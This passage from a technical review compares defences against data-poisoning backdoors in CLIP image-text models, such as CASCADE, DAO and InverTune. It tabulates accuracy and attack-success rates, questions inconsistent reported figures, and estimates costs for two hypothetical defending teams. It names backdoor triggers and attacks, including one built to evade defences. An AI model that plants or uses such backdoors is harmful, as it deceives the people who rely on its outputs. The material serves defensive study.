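A filter also removes benign pairs, about 190,000 of them in CASCADE's average result on CC3M. Losing them may do little harm. After Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of CC3M that DAO ranked as most suspicious, zero-shot accuracy over seven datasets fell by about 0.1 points, averaged over eight attacks. With a new linear classifier on the frozen encoder, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points. They attribute the small size of these drops to the useless pairs that the detector also removes, such as the placeholder pictures.

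Average accuracy can hide a loss that affects only a few subjects. If a model could no longer recognise bananas at all, its accuracy across ImageNet's thousand classes would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The benign pairs that CASCADE discards are probably often about the attacker's target, so a defender who cares about particular subjects should check how many pairs about those subjects the filter removed.

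### Accuracy and attack success over nine attacks

Chen and colleagues tested filters and fine-tuning methods against nine attacks on CC3M. The table gives the averages in per cent, with accuracy measured on ImageNet.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 80.4 |
| CleanCLIP | 54.3 | 19.7 |
| RoCLIP | 45.1 | 7.3 |
| CleanerCLIP | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| DAO | 56.1 | 3.7 |
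| InverTune | 55.9 | 0.5 |
| CASCADE | 58.2 | 0.1 |

On these figures, CASCADE is the most accurate and the most secure, and it takes only 12 extra minutes. InverTune is nearly as secure but loses three points of accuracy. CASCADE needs the model's training data and InverTune works without it, so the two aren't really competitors.

BadCLIP alone accounts for half of CleanCLIP's average attack success rate. It succeeded 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP was applied, while the other eight attacks averaged 11.0%. Without BadCLIP, RoCLIP's average falls from 7.3% to 2.3%, which puts it ahead of CleanerCLIP at 5.1%. The ranking therefore depends on which attacks the comparison includes, and it leaves out BadCLIP++, which Liang and colleagues designed to get past both kinds of defence.

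ImageNet results may also understate how much accuracy the defences lose. On six other datasets, Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 66.1% for CASCADE, 60.1% for RoCLIP and 58.3% for CleanCLIP, compared with 72.0% for CLIP without a defence. CASCADE loses about six points on these datasets, compared with less than one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 64.8%. Part of the loss may come from training on CC3M rather than from filtering, since the 72.0% appears to be the accuracy of the original public model. A fairer baseline would be the same model after training on unfiltered CC3M.

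### How reliable the averages are

The averages are only a rough guide, because several baseline figures, including CleanerCLIP's for six of the nine attacks, are identical to results in earlier papers that used different set-ups.

The attacks weren't equally strong. In Xun and colleagues' experiment, the blended trigger succeeded 68.7% of the time before any defence and 12.84% after CleanerCLIP. Chen and colleagues list the same 12.84% beside an undefended rate of 100%, which implies that CleanerCLIP reduced attack success by 87 percentage points. The original experiment shows a reduction of 56. Chen and colleagues also state a poisoning rate of 0.5%, while Xun and colleagues used 0.3%.

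Chen and colleagues list a success rate of 0.01% for the clean-label attack after CleanCLIP, compared with 11.08% in the original tests. The 0.01% figure may describe a different procedure, because it matches the control experiment on poisoned data, but the match could be a coincidence since very low rates are common.

Accuracy differences of less than a point between single results mean little, because CASCADE's own accuracy varies by almost that much. After the patch attack, it is 59.21% in the main comparison but 58.41% in a later test with what appears to be the same captioning model and settings.

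CASCADE's first stage alone gave a stranger result, an average accuracy of only 30.2%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this stage keeping few benign pairs. But if training started from the public CLIP, as the other accuracy figures suggest, the model was already about 60% accurate, and ten gentle passes over a small dataset should have changed it less than ten over a large one. Either the remaining pairs were very unrepresentative or the training differed in some way.

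None of this changes the broad finding that a good filter and a good repair method can each bring the success rate of most known attacks below 1%. We can't tell from the figures whether CASCADE is better than InverTune, or how much worse CleanerCLIP is than either.

### Comparing defences in models trained from scratch

Huang and colleagues compare the defences more evenly for a defender who trains from scratch. They poisoned CC3M at rates between 0.01% and 0.1% and trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. DAO removed 10% of the data before retraining. In one version, the researchers also added a self-supervised loss that matches images with their nearest neighbours, because RoCLIP and SafeCLIP already use such losses.

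The table averages their results, in per cent, over the eight attacks that use a trigger.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 81.9 | 100 |
| RoCLIP | 12.5 | 18.0 | 51.4 |
| SafeCLIP | 17.0 | 33.7 | 68.7 |
| DAO, ordinary retraining | 16.4 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| DAO, retraining with the added loss | 17.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

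Combining filtering with an added training loss gave the best result on all three measures. The added loss nearly eliminated the two attacks that had survived filtering, cutting the success rate to 0.2% for the attack with several triggers and targets and to 0.3% for the Nashville colour filter. It also raised accuracy by about a point, so its only drawback is the extra computing time.

The experiment doesn't include a model trained with the added loss on unfiltered data, so we can't tell exactly how much of the protection comes from the loss and how much from the filtering. The loss alone is probably not enough, because SafeCLIP uses a similar loss and the striped trigger still succeeded against SafeCLIP 68.7% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

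SafeCLIP did much worse in Huang and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own, where most attacks failed completely. Huang's team used SafeCLIP's published settings for detection, but differences in the triggers or the rest of the training may have affected the result. If their result is typical, a defender who spends 41 hours on SafeCLIP gets less protection than one who filters with DAO and trains twice.

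### Datasets of hundreds of millions of pairs

Companies train image-text models on hundreds of millions of pairs or more, but there seems to be no published test of these defences on a poisoned dataset of that size. The largest tests by Huang and colleagues used CC12M and RedCaps, a dataset of similar size collected from Reddit. On CC12M, DAO's AUROC was at least 0.99 for every attack except the clean-label attack, where it was 0.90. On RedCaps, it was 0.94 for the patch trigger and 0.89 for the clean-label attack.

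Training a model on CC12M took about 400 GPU-hours per attack. Huang and colleagues also list 64 GPU-hours for detection, but this probably covers all eight detectors they compared. Their estimate for CC3M is 16 hours per attack, which is a quarter of the CC12M figure and close to the eight detectors' combined time. DAO alone would need about an hour on four GPUs.

If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, scoring 400 million pairs, the size of CLIP's original dataset, would take about 170 GPU-hours with DAO and 100 with CASCADE. Anyone who can train on that much data has enough compute for either. But DAO also needs the first model, which would take about 17,000 GPU-hours to train at 30 passes over the data.

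Training the detector on a random tenth of the data would take less compute, but that tenth would contain only about a tenth of the poisoned pairs. The detector might then fail to learn the trigger, in which case the poisoned images would not look isolated. CASCADE avoids this problem because its models don't have to learn the trigger.

It is less clear whether either filter would still detect the attack in a dataset of 400 million pairs. The lowest poisoning rate in these tests, 0.01%, would mean 40,000 poisoned pairs, but an attacker who planted 1,000 would poison only 0.00025% of the data. DAO should work better when poisoned pairs are rarer, as long as the model still learns the trigger, but CASCADE would struggle to find enough of them for its reference set. Removing 10% of the data would also discard 40 million pairs, nearly all benign.

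Tests on the public CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs, don't fill this gap because researchers added the backdoors later, through brief fine-tuning.

### Two teams choose a defence

Suppose a team has scraped 3 million pairs and wants to train a CLIP model from scratch on four A100s. It has no clean pairs and no reason to suspect a particular attack. At Huang and colleagues' speed, ordinary training takes about 130 GPU-hours, or 33 hours on four GPUs. The table shows the estimated cost of each plan, assuming that CASCADE flags its average share of benign pairs and that DAO removes 10% of the data.

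| Plan | GPU-hours | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 130 | 0 |
| CASCADE, then training | 124 | 170,000 |
| DAO, then training | 250 | 300,000 |
| Both filters, then training | 240–250 | 300,000–470,000 |

CASCADE slightly reduces the total time because training on fewer pairs saves more time than scoring takes. It is the obvious choice if the team can train the model only once. But an attacker is likely to plant only a few hundred pairs, and Chen and colleagues didn't test CASCADE at such a low poisoning rate.

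If the team can spare another 30 hours, it should use DAO with a ResNet-50, which worked well when 0.01% of the pairs, or 300, were poisoned with a patch. It could also run CASCADE, which takes a few more minutes, to look for mismatched pairs that DAO misses, after checking that the two filters together don't remove too many pairs about any one subject. The final run should include the nearest-neighbour loss, which would lengthen it somewhat.

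The second team has downloaded a model and has one GPU but no training data. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy of a well-known one, the easiest defence is to download it again from the original publisher, or to compare its cryptographic hash with the original's. Either option takes minutes and does not reduce the model's accuracy.

The choice is harder if a third party has adapted the model, for instance to recognise shop products, because there may be no clean original. InverTune is a good first step. It would take about an hour and a half on hardware like that in the *GARD* comparison, and ImageNet can supply the images. The team should add its own product names to the list of possible targets, because Sun and colleagues searched only ImageNet's classes.

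If no target stands out, the team could use PAR, which takes another two and a half hours and needs about 250,000 clean or artificially generated pairs. The team can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, so it has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose, say three points. It could then raise the learning rate until accuracy on its own products falls by that amount. A team that needs the model only for a fixed list of products could more simply fine-tune the image encoder on clean labelled photos of them.
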